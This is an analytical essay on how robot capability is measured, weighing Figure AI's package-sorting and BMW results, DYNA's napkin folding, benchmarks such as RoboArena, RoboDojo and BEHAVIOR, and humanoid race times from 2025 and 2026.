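Figure AI has published some of the most detailed evidence of a humanoid robot doing a repetitive job. The robot picks up packages from a conveyor belt and turns each one barcode-down for a scanner. *Scaling Helix* reports that the time per package fell from about 5.0 to 4.05 seconds in three months, while the share of correctly placed barcodes rose from about 70% to about 95%.

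These two headline results may not belong to the same version of the policy. In the detailed results, the version that placed 94.4% of barcodes correctly took 4.31 seconds per package. A larger network cut the time to 4.05 seconds "while holding accuracy above 92%". If its accuracy was 92%, it would place about 820 barcodes correctly and 71 incorrectly every hour, compared with about 790 and 47 for the slower version. A warehouse that pays someone to deal with unreadable packages might prefer the slower version.

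Figure has also shown an uncut hour of this work, which is much harder to cherry-pick than a short clip. The hour covers nearly 900 packages. If errors are independent, a robot that gets 80% of packages right on average would get close to 80% in almost every hour, and its best hour out of a hundred would probably reach only about 83%. Filming many hours and showing the best one therefore wouldn't make a bad robot look good, but the company can still choose the belt, the packages and the day.

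In May 2026, Figure livestreamed its newer Figure 03 robots doing the same kind of work. The company planned an eight-hour run and then let it continue. According to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, the robots sorted more than 28,000 packages in the first 24 hours. That is about one every 3.1 seconds. Noqta (2026) puts the human average for this kind of task at around 3 seconds.

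Figure also staged a ten-hour contest between a robot and an intern. Müller (2026) reports in *Simply fascinating* that the intern won, averaging 2.79 seconds per package to the robot's 2.83.

Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, wrote that the first day had passed with "zero failures". He can't have meant zero mistakes, because in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard describes packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and one that a robot knocked off the conveyor. At the 95% accuracy Figure reported for its earlier version, the robots would have got about 1,400 barcodes wrong in the first 24 hours. Howard found the length of the run impressive, but thought the robots still looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a logistics centre. She added that they were doing only one small part of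 package sorting.

The 24 hours are also the workstation's operating time, not any single robot's. Three robots took turns at first, and a fourth joined later. If the three had split the first day equally, each would have worked eight hours.

TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* reports that some viewers doubted the robots were working on their own. Uncut footage can't rule out remote control, because operators can work in shifts. But a remotely controlled robot is usually slower than a person doing the job by hand, so hidden operators would probably have struggled to stay within 2% of the intern's pace.

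The time per package fell from 5.0 seconds to 2.83, so throughput rose by 77%, which is less than one doubling. Part of the gain may come from the new robot body, and the packages may have been different. The robot is now so close to human speed that accuracy probably matters more than getting faster.

### DYNA's napkins and laundry

DYNA Robotics' 24-hour napkin-folding run, which had a 99.4% success rate, used two fixed arms, not a humanoid. The arms took each napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin. Pierce (2025), in *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins*, reports more than 850 napkins, while SiliconANGLE (2025) reports more than 700 and describes the run as an internal test. Both counts could be true, but 850 napkins works out to about 35 an hour and 700 to about 29.

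The robot folded 850 napkins, averaging one every 102 seconds. DYNA put its speed at 60% of a person's, which would mean that a person takes about a minute to fold a napkin. That seems slow for four folds. The 60% figure may leave out pauses and retries. If so, the robot's output was less than 60% of a person's.

DYNA has since put robots to work in hotels and laundries, where they run for up to 16 hours a day, according to heise online. Customers who keep using a robot that much presumably find it useful, which internal tests can't show. But the success rate of over 99% that heise online reports comes from internal tests. The rate in a working laundry could be lower, leaving staff to refold more towels, or higher, because the robot repeats the same job all day.

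### Figure 02 at BMW

The BMW plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, is the best place to check a humanoid robot company's account, because BMW, the customer, has also described the work. After a first trial that BMW Group says lasted several weeks, Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, did one job in the body shop. It picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a fixture, where conventional industrial robots welded them together.

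In February 2025, Adcock wrote that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one Figure robot was working at any given time, and that it was practising with parts outside production hours. The robot moved to live production some time in March, still working alone and doing the same job. In a video of the production work that Figure released that spring, a second robot stood idle beside the first. BMW declined to comment on the difference between the two accounts, and Figure did not respond.

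Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* later reported totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts over 11 months. A BMW press release by Torka, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, confirms the total of more than 30,000 cars but gives the period as ten months. heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s* has the same totals as Figure's post, so it adds little independent support.

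Some arithmetic makes these totals easier to interpret:

- The robot loaded three parts in each cycle, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, apparently one for each car. Its contribution to a car was to put three pieces of metal in place for welding.
- Figure says the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 weeks. Figure itself mentions "six months of daily runtime", so the 11 months must include a good deal of testing or part-time work. That fits BMW's statement about the early months.
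- BMW's process required a full cycle every 84 seconds. Dividing 1,250 hours by 30,000 cycles gives 150 seconds. Some of those hours may have gone into tests or waiting for the line, so the robot was not necessarily too slow. But the totals don't show that it kept up, either.

Figure set three targets for the job: the 84-second cycle, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. A ten-hour shift allows about 430 cycles, so a robot could load parts wrongly four times in that shift and still meet the accuracy target. Figure's post gives the targets but not the results. It mentions "every intervention logged", so the company has a record of how often people stepped in, but it did not publish the number.

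Figure was more open about the hardware. The forearm failed more often than any other part because its electronics and moving cables had to fit into a tight, hot space. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. A short demonstration would probably not have exposed the problem.

By 2026, Figure 03 had arrived at the same plant to sort loose parts into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a "first demonstration" and gives no speed or success rate. The task is harder than loading sheet metal, so BMW's interest suggests the first pilot went reasonably well. Still, nobody can calculate a rate of improvement from the two projects, because both the robot and the task changed.

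### What visitors and breakdowns reveal

Visitors can sometimes measure a robot's speed that a company's video leaves out. In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched a Galbot robot move boxes from a shelf into a chute at a pharmaceutical warehouse in China. The robot took around 40 seconds per box, or about 90 boxes an hour. Galbot said its newer deployments were twice as fast, but that figure comes from the company, not from an outside observer.

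Agility Robotics, whose humanoids move containers in a warehouse, discovered a fault through long use that no demonstration would have shown. Some of its older robots began to fall over when they crouched, but worked perfectly once they stood up again. The company found that a circuit board in the leg bent slightly over thousands of steps, until crouching pulled a cable loose. Agility keeps its working robots in enclosures away from people, so the falls were less dangerous than they would have been in a home.

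### Why outsiders rarely test the leading US models

Understanding Robots says there is almost no independent evaluation of the top American robot models. Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, but testing a robot policy requires a robot, and most of the leading US companies have not released their models. Generalist's GEN-1.5, DYNA's DYNA-2 and Skild's S1 have all done impressive things in videos and blog posts, but the public has little other evidence of what they can do.

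Most of the American models on public leaderboards come from organisations with a reason to share them. The Allen Institute for AI is a research institute, and Nvidia benefits commercially when other people build on its models. The main exception is Physical Intelligence, which released π0.5 in 2025. It has since developed newer models, so even a careful test of π0.5 would not show what its best robots can do now.

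Another obstacle is that trials on real robots take so much time and labour. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tests models on just six tasks. Companies also have little to gain from a broad test, since a robot that does the one job its customer needs well could still score poorly on twenty others. In China, some of the country's strongest robotics companies compete publicly at the World Humanoid Robot Games, but the United States has far fewer such events.

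Without such tests, nobody outside the companies can say which US model is best, or how much better it is than last year's. Understanding Robots predicts that this will change as robots move into homes, where outsiders can watch them.

### From edited clip to audited record

The table below ranks the kinds of evidence roughly from weakest to strongest. Companies generally have less control over what outsiders see in the lower rows. The order of the fifth and sixth rows depends on the purpose, because an independent test is better for comparing two robots, while a customer's experience is better for judging whether a robot does useful work. Evidence in any row is much weaker if the company doesn't disclose whether the robot was remotely controlled.

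| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edited clip | The robot's body can make the movements shown | Autonomy, speed, number of failed takes | 1X's Neo launch |
| 2. Live demonstration | The robot can do the task in front of outsiders | Success rate, performance elsewhere | Generalist's phone packing |
| 3. Company's own test results | A success rate, if the company counted fairly | Whether it did, and how it chose the test | DYNA's napkin run |
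| 4. Long uncut public run | Pace, stoppages and visible errors | Performance outside the prepared workstation | Figure's livestream |
| 5. Work that a customer confirms | The robot did a real job for months | Error and intervention rates, unless published | Figure 02 at BMW |
| 6. Independent test with a published method | How two robots compare on the same tasks | Reliability over months of work | Tests of openly released models such as π0.5 |
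| 7. Audited field record | Output, errors, interventions and breakdowns for every shift | Performance in other jobs | The BMW pilot, if Figure and BMW released the logs and let an outsider check them |

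## Which tests allow robots to be compared?

Two robots' results are comparable only if both took the same test. This is easy to arrange for language models because an evaluator can send every model the same questions. A common test for robots has to fix the task, the objects, the starting states, the scoring and the help people may give. Even then, a detail nobody thought to fix can determine the result. Understanding Robots describes a humanoid from Fauna Robotics that walked well on almost every surface until one rough, high-friction carpet tripped it up. The ranking of two robots in a carpet-walking test might therefore depend on which carpet the evaluator used.

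### Why robot tests are hard to share

An evaluator can ask a language model 250 questions in parallel, but running 250 physical tasks takes many robots or a lot of time. Somebody also usually has to put the objects back after every attempt. Robots break down and overheat, so a robot may not be in the same condition in the last trial as in the first.

Robots' bodies differ too. Joint positions, sensor placement and heat build-up often matter more than the policy, according to *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?*. Evaluators can therefore compare policies by running them all on the same model of robot, or compare whole robots by letting each company bring its own machine. The essay suggests that a fair comparison of Figure 03, Tesla's Optimus and 1X's Neo would look like a contest between people, with all three loading a dishwasher in a test kitchen.

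Few laboratories can afford many robots. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes HomeRobot, a contest at Meta in which robots had to find household objects and move them. About 60 teams submitted entries in simulation, but the organisers tested only three entries in a real apartment, and only briefly. The robot cost $25,000, which was probably too much for most teams to buy one for practice.

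Even a well-run contest may not measure progress. In *Measuring progress in robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2019) distinguishes competing against an opponent, as in football, from competing on a task, as in javelin throwing. Javelin throwers can compare distances without meeting, so the sport has world records. A football score depends on the other team, so two 3–0 wins ten years apart don't show whether football has improved. To find a trend in robot capability, researchers need tests that score performance on a task, as javelin throwing does.

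### Physical tests for whole humanoids

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots that ended in 2015, the US Defense Department's research agency had teams attempt a common set of tasks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed the tests. NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from April 2026, describes the challenge as the last time anyone rigorously measured humanoids against one another. The challenge's results provide a starting point for a trend, but there are no later scores to compare them with.

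NIST now wants to establish a new baseline. Its proposed tasks cover basic walking and handling, moving and handling at the same time, working in confined spaces, and a small amount of reasoning about the scene. Most come from existing NIST test methods, which already have numerical measures of performance. All the tasks fit on a compact apparatus. NIST plans to build a limited number of copies and give them to American manufacturers and regional test centres. It will also publish the designs so others can build the apparatus or reproduce it in simulation.

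Companies could run the tests themselves or send a robot to NIST or a test centre. Self-testing would have some of the same problems as company demonstrations, unless somebody checks how many attempts each company made. NIST also plans to combine the results and keep manufacturers anonymous if they ask. That would make the results less useful to a customer choosing between two humanoids, but the best result each year would still be enough to measure progress.

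A bigger limitation is that NIST intends the tasks to represent the minimum a buyer should expect from a commercial humanoid. Once most humanoids pass, only measures such as completion time could still show improvement. In late May 2026, NIST was still looking for participants and for agreement on the tasks, according to The Robot Report's *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026).

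### Crowdsourced comparisons of robot arms

Tests of policies are further along, because several laboratories can buy the same arm. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) connected seven universities that had the same set-up, a single seven-jointed arm with a gripper and cameras on a movable table. The people running the tests chose the tasks.

An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, which picks them at random and hides their names. The evaluator sets up any scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting states. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses a winner and explains the choice. The first round produced 612 comparisons among seven policies.

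A standard way to turn such wins into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The probability that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))).

A gap of 1 in ability means A wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Atreya and colleagues adjusted the model for the difficulty of each task, because a task so easy that both policies succeed, or so hard that both fail, reveals little about which policy is better. To check the method, they also ran all seven policies on all the tasks, for a total of 4,284 attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, the crowdsourced ranking came closer to the ranking from this exhaustive test than a conventional test at one site did.

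RoboArena's predictions depend only on the gaps in ability between policies, so if every policy improved equally, the ratings would stay the same. The ratings can show progress only if old policies remain in the pool and evaluators keep testing them against new ones.

*What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that π0.5, an old policy from Physical Intelligence, has stayed far more competitive than language models of a similar age. It was still second on the leaderboard of *RoboLab*, the simulation benchmark. This is some evidence against very rapid progress among openly available policies, although the best private ones rarely appear on these leaderboards.

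According to the same essay, some teams volunteered as RoboArena evaluators but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. This can distort the ranking, because a team that recognised its own policy could raise that policy's rating by abandoning comparisons it was losing. RoboArena now marks entries with few comparisons, including a model from the Chinese startup Spirit that was competing for first place.

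### Fixed tests on shared robots

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and kept almost all test conditions the same. The physical part of the benchmark has 18 tasks, six on each of three models of two-armed robot, with ten trials per task. Developers can connect a policy to the robots over the internet. Before each trial, a person matches the scene to a stored image, and three evaluators later score the recording without knowing which policy produced it. The paper lists RoboChallenge, from 2025, among existing benchmarks that use physical robots.

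Few robot tests separate the limits of the hardware from those of the policy as clearly as the one by Chen and colleagues. When they froze the results on 3 July 2026, π0.5 was the best of ten policies, with a success rate of 12.8%. Expert operators controlling the same robots remotely succeeded in every trial, so the arms, grippers and cameras were good enough for these tasks and the failures came from the policies.

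### How averaging decides who is first

RoboDojo also has 42 simulated tasks in five categories. Generalisation tasks change the lighting, background, objects and clutter. Precision tasks include inserting tubes into narrow holes, and Long-Horizon tasks need many steps in a row. In one Memory task, the robot must remember an object that has disappeared along a conveyor belt and later pick a matching one. Open tasks combine skills from the training data in ways the data doesn't include.

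The overall score is the mean of the five categories, not of the 42 tasks. Since there are twelve Generalisation tasks and only six Memory tasks, each Memory task counts twice as much as each Generalisation task. These are the success rates of the two leading policies in July 2026 and of expert human operators:

| Category and number of tasks | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | Spatial Forcing | Human operators |
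|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (12) | 8.4% | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision (8) | 8.0% | 10.6% | 64.0% |
| Long-Horizon (8) | 14.9% | 14.6% | 74.3% |
| Memory (6) | 12.1% | 4.1% | 74.3% |
| Open (8) | 0.6% | 1.6% | 79.8% |
| Mean of the five categories | 8.8% | 8.0% | 76.0% |
| Mean without Memory | 8.0% | 9.0% | 76.5% |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA came first on RoboDojo even though Spatial Forcing did better in three of the five categories. Without the six Memory tasks, Spatial Forcing would have led. Both averages are valid, but which policy ranks first depends partly on how much weight the benchmark's designers gave to memory.

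The effect was larger when GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, was tested in the autumn. Understanding Robots reports that Astra briefly had the highest average in simulation, ahead of specialised policies from companies such as Physical Intelligence. Astra did very well on tasks that need knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but poorly on precise movements. The specialised policies had the opposite strengths.

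Such a result is easier to achieve because the other policies have low scores. A system that always completed four of the eight Open tasks but failed the other 38 tasks every time, including inserting a tube, would still average 10%, more than any policy in the July results.

Understanding Robots suggests that another model might have come first if there had been a couple more tasks of the kind Astra was bad at. Under the formula in the July paper, that depends on which category the tasks are added to. Precision would still count for a fifth of the total however many tasks it had, but adding fiddly tasks to the other categories, or creating a sixth category, could easily change the order.

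RoboDojo has since split its simulation leaderboard. VLAs and world models, which predict how a scene will change, are now listed separately from agent-based systems such as Astra. Each list is easier to interpret, but anyone plotting the best RoboDojo score over time has to choose which one to follow.

### Do simulated results hold on real robots?

RoboDojo tested ten policies both in simulation and on physical robots, which allows a rough check of how well the two sets of scores agree. InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation but second on physical robots. Across all ten policies, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

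Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. InternVLA-A1 came second in the physical trials with 13 successes in 180, while X-VLA, which came second of the ten in simulation, had six. Chen and colleagues also deliberately did not match the tasks in the two parts, so comparing the results can't directly measure the sim-to-real gap. For example, π0.5 did better on the physical robots (12.8%) than in simulation (6.9%), which mostly suggests that the simulated tasks were harder for it.

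NVIDIA, whose staff run the *RoboLab* tests, says that RoboLab's simulated ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's ranking on real arms. NVIDIA sells simulation technology and has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because both benchmarks consist largely of picking things up and putting them down. Even a perfect match in rank would not show how often the policies succeed on real robots. If every policy succeeded half as often on a real robot as in simulation, the ranking would still be correct, but a customer relying on the simulated figures would expect twice the real success rate.

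### Has any test run unchanged for long enough?

The best candidate is BEHAVIOR, a simulated benchmark in which a wheeled robot with two arms does household jobs such as cooking, cleaning and tidying across several rooms. The first BEHAVIOR Challenge, in 2025, had 50 tasks. For the second, the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) website lists 100 tasks and four new scenes. The first 50 tasks follow the 2025 descriptions, so some scores can be compared across the two years.

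Contestants receive a Q-score, which gives partial credit for the share of a task's goals that the robot achieves. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* for 2025, the winning team had a Q-score of 0.26 on the public starting states and fully completed 11.2% of the tasks. Three other teams fully completed more tasks on the same states, led by one from Nvidia at 14.4%. Giving partial credit therefore affected the ranking here too.

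*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system called A²-MEAS reached a Q-score of 0.62 on the same 50 tasks and completed 41.4% of its attempts. The best Q-score rose by a factor of 2.4 in about a year, and the best full success rate by a factor of 2.9. This is strong evidence of rapid improvement on these tasks, but a Q-score can't exceed 1, so the best score can't double again.

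*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) reports a smaller gain for a second entry, from 0.260 to 0.371 on the 2025 tasks. The earlier score matches the winning score from 2025, so the entry is probably from the team that won that year. The paper attributes the gain to further training, demonstrations of the 50 new tasks, a better model and bug fixes. The entry came ninth overall.

The comparison calls for caution because both 2026 scores are the teams' own measurements and the software changed. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) update log records that, during the contest, the organisers corrected errors in the training data and fixed how the simulator set up scenes and calculated scores when it ran several attempts at once. They found no difference in performance between the two releases they accepted for 2026, but the 2025 version might have produced different scores.

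Tasks with the same Q-score can also have very different success rates. A²-MEAS scored 0.70 both for spraying fruit trees and for tidying a bathroom, but it finished the first job in seven of ten attempts and the second in only two. Results for individual tasks are noisy too. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), which describes the second-placed entry, reports success rates of 90%, 60% and 100% for unloading a car in three rounds of validation. Averaging over many tasks removes much of this noise, so the totals are more reliable than the result for any single task.

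Two contests still give only two points in time, and any of the growth curves could fit them. Other tests have even shorter records. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, released the first previews of its robot tests only in October and November 2026. Contests also change between editions. AGIBOT (2026), a Chinese robot maker, drew 526 teams to a competition with a final on real humanoids, but it had replaced the previous year's Manipulation track with one that also tests reasoning and planning. Organisers have good reasons for such changes, but each change makes old scores harder to compare with new ones.

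### Saturation and memorisation

Even if a test doesn't change, it can stop being useful as scores approach 100%, because the remaining differences between policies become too small to measure. NVIDIA argues that policies quickly reach this point on benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks, and that a score loses much of its meaning once every reported score is above 90%. A test can also be so hard that nearly every policy scores zero. On RoboDojo's simulated tasks, ten of the 30 policies succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, so the test barely distinguishes between those ten.

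A robot may also score highly on a fixed test by memorising it. LIBERO, one of the most widely used simulated benchmarks for robot arms, has groups of tasks that vary the layout, the objects or the goal. If the test scenes look much like the training scenes, a robot can succeed by repeating movements that worked in training. Evaluators can expose this by changing the scene while keeping the task the same.

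Chen and colleagues did so for the twelve Generalisation tasks. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA had the best score in familiar scenes, 22.0 out of 100, but its score fell 93%, to 1.6, when they changed the lighting, background, objects and clutter. Spatial Forcing's score fell less, from 21.3 to 7.0. The two policies were almost level in familiar scenes, so a benchmark without the altered scenes would not have shown the difference that matters most in an ordinary home.

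A policy that does worse in the altered scenes may have memorised its movements, or it may recognise a cup on a cluttered table but misjudge the cup's position by a centimetre. In either case, its score in familiar scenes is a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

BEHAVIOR includes some changes of this kind. In seven of ten public test scenes for cooking bacon, the tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below its position in all 199 training demonstrations. A person would hardly notice the change, but a robot that had learned to reach only to the training height would miss the tray.

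### When researchers pursue the score

Müller argues that benchmarks can hold robotics back when people start to treat a measure of progress as the goal, which he calls the measure-target confusion. A benchmark has to be specific to be repeatable, whereas roboticists want machines that cope with many situations. An industrial robot that makes a certain number of welds per minute in one factory will do the same in the next, because the manufacturer can reproduce the conditions. But a self-driving car's speed on a closed track doesn't show how it would handle traffic.

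He gives an example from speech recognition, where a senior researcher told him that shared benchmarks had been extremely useful but had also stifled the field. People designed their systems for the tests and ignored information that the tests left out, such as a speaker's gestures and facial expressions. Robotics may now face the same problem. The BEHAVIOR organisers had to forbid teams from repeating a task and submitting the best result, and they hid the leaderboard during the final week so that teams could not tune their entries to it.

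Without common tests, the public has to rely on companies to show what their robots can do. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM International points out in The Robot Report that investors have put billions into humanoids while there is still no agreed way to measure their abilities. "Marketing videos have filled the gap," he writes. Prather has a professional interest in standards, but company demonstrations are weak evidence, which supports his point.

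The two positions are compatible, because Müller also wants better benchmarks, along with tests in real life and expert judgement. His warning applies most strongly to tests that developers can practise. RoboArena reduces that problem because nobody knows which task an evaluator will choose next, but the changing tasks also make its ratings hard to compare across years. RoboDojo compromises by basing its main score on public scenes and using hidden ones to catch policies that work only on the public ones. A fixed set of hidden tasks would probably be best for measuring a trend, as long as the organisers rerun old policies on it whenever they change the software.

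### Why there is no general robot index

For language models, evaluators can combine many tests into one score, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. *Understanding Robots* says nothing similar exists yet for robots. Such an index requires many systems that have each taken several of the same tests, and the tests must mostly rank those systems in the same order.

Robot models are hard to compare across tests because most of the leading American companies have not released theirs, and a policy trained for one arm may need new training data before it can control another. Where tests do overlap, their results can differ sharply. While Spirit's model was competing for first place on RoboArena, a model listed as Spirit v1.5 ranked 28th of 30 in RoboDojo's simulation and ninth of ten on its physical robots. The different arms, the training or the small number of comparisons on RoboArena may explain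 the gap, but an index combining the tests would still have to average the results.

An index for a narrower group of robots looks more feasible. The same four policies scored highest in both RoboDojo's Generalisation and Precision categories, so for specialised policies on one type of robot, the two skills may be related closely enough to justify a single number. Astra doesn't fit that pattern, because its knowledge is far ahead of its precision. Humanoids would fit it even less, since an index would also have to cover balance, strength and endurance. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing test some of these directly, but a robot that ran 100 metres there faster than any human hit a barrier because it couldn't stop.

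## How fast are humanoid bodies and movement improving?

Winning speeds in humanoid robot races more than doubled between 2025 and 2026 over 100 metres, 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the half-marathon. Races are unusually good for comparing robots over time because the distances stay the same, although the rules and the amount of human help have changed. It is harder to track how long a humanoid can work before it overheats. The number of humanoids built each year is better documented and has recently doubled about every six months.

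### Race results in 2025 and 2026

Beijing hosted the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025 and the second in August 2026. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) lists the best results from both. Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) gives the winning times in the city's humanoid half-marathon as 2 hours 40 minutes in 2025 and 50 minutes 26 seconds in April 2026. The table converts these times to average speeds and compares them with the men's world records.

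| Race | Best time, 2025 | Best time, 2026 | Speed, 2025 | Speed, 2026 | Increase | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 4.7 m/s | 11.6 m/s | 2.5 times | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 4.5 m/s | 10.5 m/s | 2.3 times | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3.8 m/s | 10.6 m/s | 2.8 times | 7.3 m/s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min | 50:26 | 2.2 m/s | 7.0 m/s | 3.2 times | 6.1 m/s |

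Jumping improved even more. The best standing high jump went from 0.96 to 3.40 metres, and the best standing long jump from 1.25 to 4.83 metres.

Some reports, including Understanding AI's, give 8.86 seconds for the 2026 sprint instead of 8.64. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, ran 8.86 in the round before the final and 8.64 in the final on 26 August, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026). The same article puts the best time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", which is probably a mistake, since Euronews' *В Пекине завершились первые игры роботов-гуманоидов* (2025), published when the first Games ended, gives 21.50.

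Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that robots of the same model had already run 9.39, 9.34 and 9.32 seconds on the opening day. The best speed rose by 9% in less than a week, so a comparison between years depends a little on which run is used. But the large gain since 2025 was not due to chance, since all four robots in the 400-metre final finished within two seconds of one another, even though they were of two different models.

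If speed grew exponentially between the two years, it doubled about every nine months over 100 metres and about every seven months over the half-marathon. Two years of results aren't enough to tell whether the growth was exponential. The 2025 results were also easy to improve on, since the winning sprinter that year moved at the pace of a person on a brisk run.

Robots also slow down less than people as the distance grows. The human record speed is 30% lower over 1,500 metres than over 100 metres, while the robots' best speed was 9% lower. Muscles tire within seconds at full effort, but a motor can keep going until it overheats or the battery runs down.

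### What else changed between the races

In 2025, operators ran behind the robots with remote controls. In 2026 the robots were too fast for that, says Chen Bin, who manages the athletics events, in Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026). Operators now only give the command to start. The 2026 rules required full autonomy in every track race except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. The gain in speed is more impressive because the robots had less human help. But part of the gain may come from no longer having an operator run behind the robot, since the operator couldn't keep up at 11 metres per second.

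Navigation changed too. Most of the autonomous robots in 2025 used cameras to follow the white lane markings, and many drifted out of their lanes. In 2026, robots located themselves to within centimetres using a scanner on the head and a three-dimensional map of the arena made before the races, so they no longer needed to see the lines. This method would not help a robot in a street or building that nobody had mapped.

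The half-marathon allowed more help than the track races. In 2026, 38% of the entries ran autonomously, and people piloted the rest remotely. All the robots followed a course they had rehearsed, with support crews behind them. The winner, a robot called Lightning from the phone maker Honor, crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers stood it up again. Rodney Brooks dismissed the race as a publicity stunt. But Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University who has long trained two-legged robots, told Scientific American that the robots were autonomous in the way that early self-driving cars were when they could stay in a lane.

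The number of teams also grew, from about 20 to more than 100 in the half-marathon and from 280 to 666 in the Games. A larger field tends to produce a faster winner even if the average team hasn't improved. The larger field can't explain most of the gain, because Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in both years, but it is a reason not to treat the winning time as typical of humanoids.

### Running without being able to stop

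The organisers put crash mats at the end of the 100-metre track because the robots could not brake in time. The robot that ran it in 9.39 seconds lost its balance afterwards and crashed. Others hit the safety wall hard enough to throw sparks, according to Yicai Global's *Robots Break Human Records But Also Suffer Epic Fails* (2026). Gao Dawei, an engineer for one of the Tiangong teams, told Xinhua's *工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”* (2026) that the crashes were a compromise to get the most performance out of the robots. TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* (2026) reports that researchers have made sprinting robots stop in simulation, but not yet on real machines.

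As a robot's speed increases, stopping gets harder faster than running does, because the energy of a moving body grows with the square of its speed. A robot moving at 11.6 metres per second has about six times as much energy as the same robot at 4.7. If it could slow down by 5 metres per second every second, it would need about 13 metres to stop, compared with about two at the lower speed. Races are timed only to the finish line, so leaving out braking doesn't hurt a team's result. A robot working near people would need to be able to stop at any moment, so its safe speed would probably be far below its racing speed.

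### Why sprint speed can't double again

Speed over 100 metres cannot physically keep growing by the same factor every year, because the winning time would be about 3.5 seconds in 2027 and 1.4 seconds in 2028.

A robot starting from rest can accelerate only as hard as its feet can grip the track. To double its average speed, Tiangong Ultra would have to finish in 4.32 seconds. The lowest acceleration that achieves this is a constant one, all the way to the line:

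a = 2d / t² = 2 × 100 / 4.32² ≈ 10.7 m/s²

That is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity, so the feet would have to push backwards with more force than the robot weighs. Rubber soles on a dry track grip with a force roughly equal to the runner's weight, so they would probably slip. Spikes might help, but the robot would still have to cross the line at about 167 km/h. It would also have to overcome air resistance, which takes power that rises with the cube of speed, so doubling the speed takes eight times the power.

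The sprint record can still fall by a second or two, but doubling the average speed looks out of reach for anything that runs on legs. The half-marathon has more room for improvement. Doubling its winning speed would require about 14 metres per second. Lightning has reportedly reached 14.5 in a 100-metre test, but it would have to hold almost that speed for 25 minutes. Jumping is also limited, because the energy needed rises in proportion to height. Another year of growth at the same rate would require a standing jump of 12 metres.

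### Learning to run in simulation

Engineers used to write much of a walking robot's control program by hand, but most now train it with reinforcement learning in simulation. The program, called a policy, receives the robot's joint angles, body tilt and a desired speed, and training rewards it for matching that speed without falling or wasting energy. Developers usually vary the floor friction, the weight of the parts and the strength of the motors during training, so that the policy still works when the real robot differs slightly from the simulated one.

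The method predates the recent races. In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot that Fern helped build, ran five kilometres outdoors. His collaborator Jonathan Hurst believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its own running outdoors using reinforcement learning. Hurst told Scientific American that perhaps six people in robotics understood its significance. Teams around the world now do the same at a fraction of the cost.

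Simulation can also produce movements that a person might not think of. Tiangong Omni, a smaller robot that won its 400-metre race, takes bends with its knees close to the ground, its body pitched forward and its arms nearly still. Han Gang, a motion control specialist at the Beijing centre, says the robot learned this posture in simulation. Developers can also start from recordings of people moving, as the Tiangong team did for the obstacle races, and include falls so that the robot learns to get up.

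Dancing suits this kind of training even better than running does, because the developers know every step in advance. At China's televised Spring Festival Gala in 2025, Unitree's humanoids walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. A year later they performed spins, jumps and backflips in time with human performers. Developers could train the policy on the exact movements it would perform, on a flat, fixed floor. Fung (2026) similarly points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* that a sprinting robot's destination is known and the finish line doesn't change shape.

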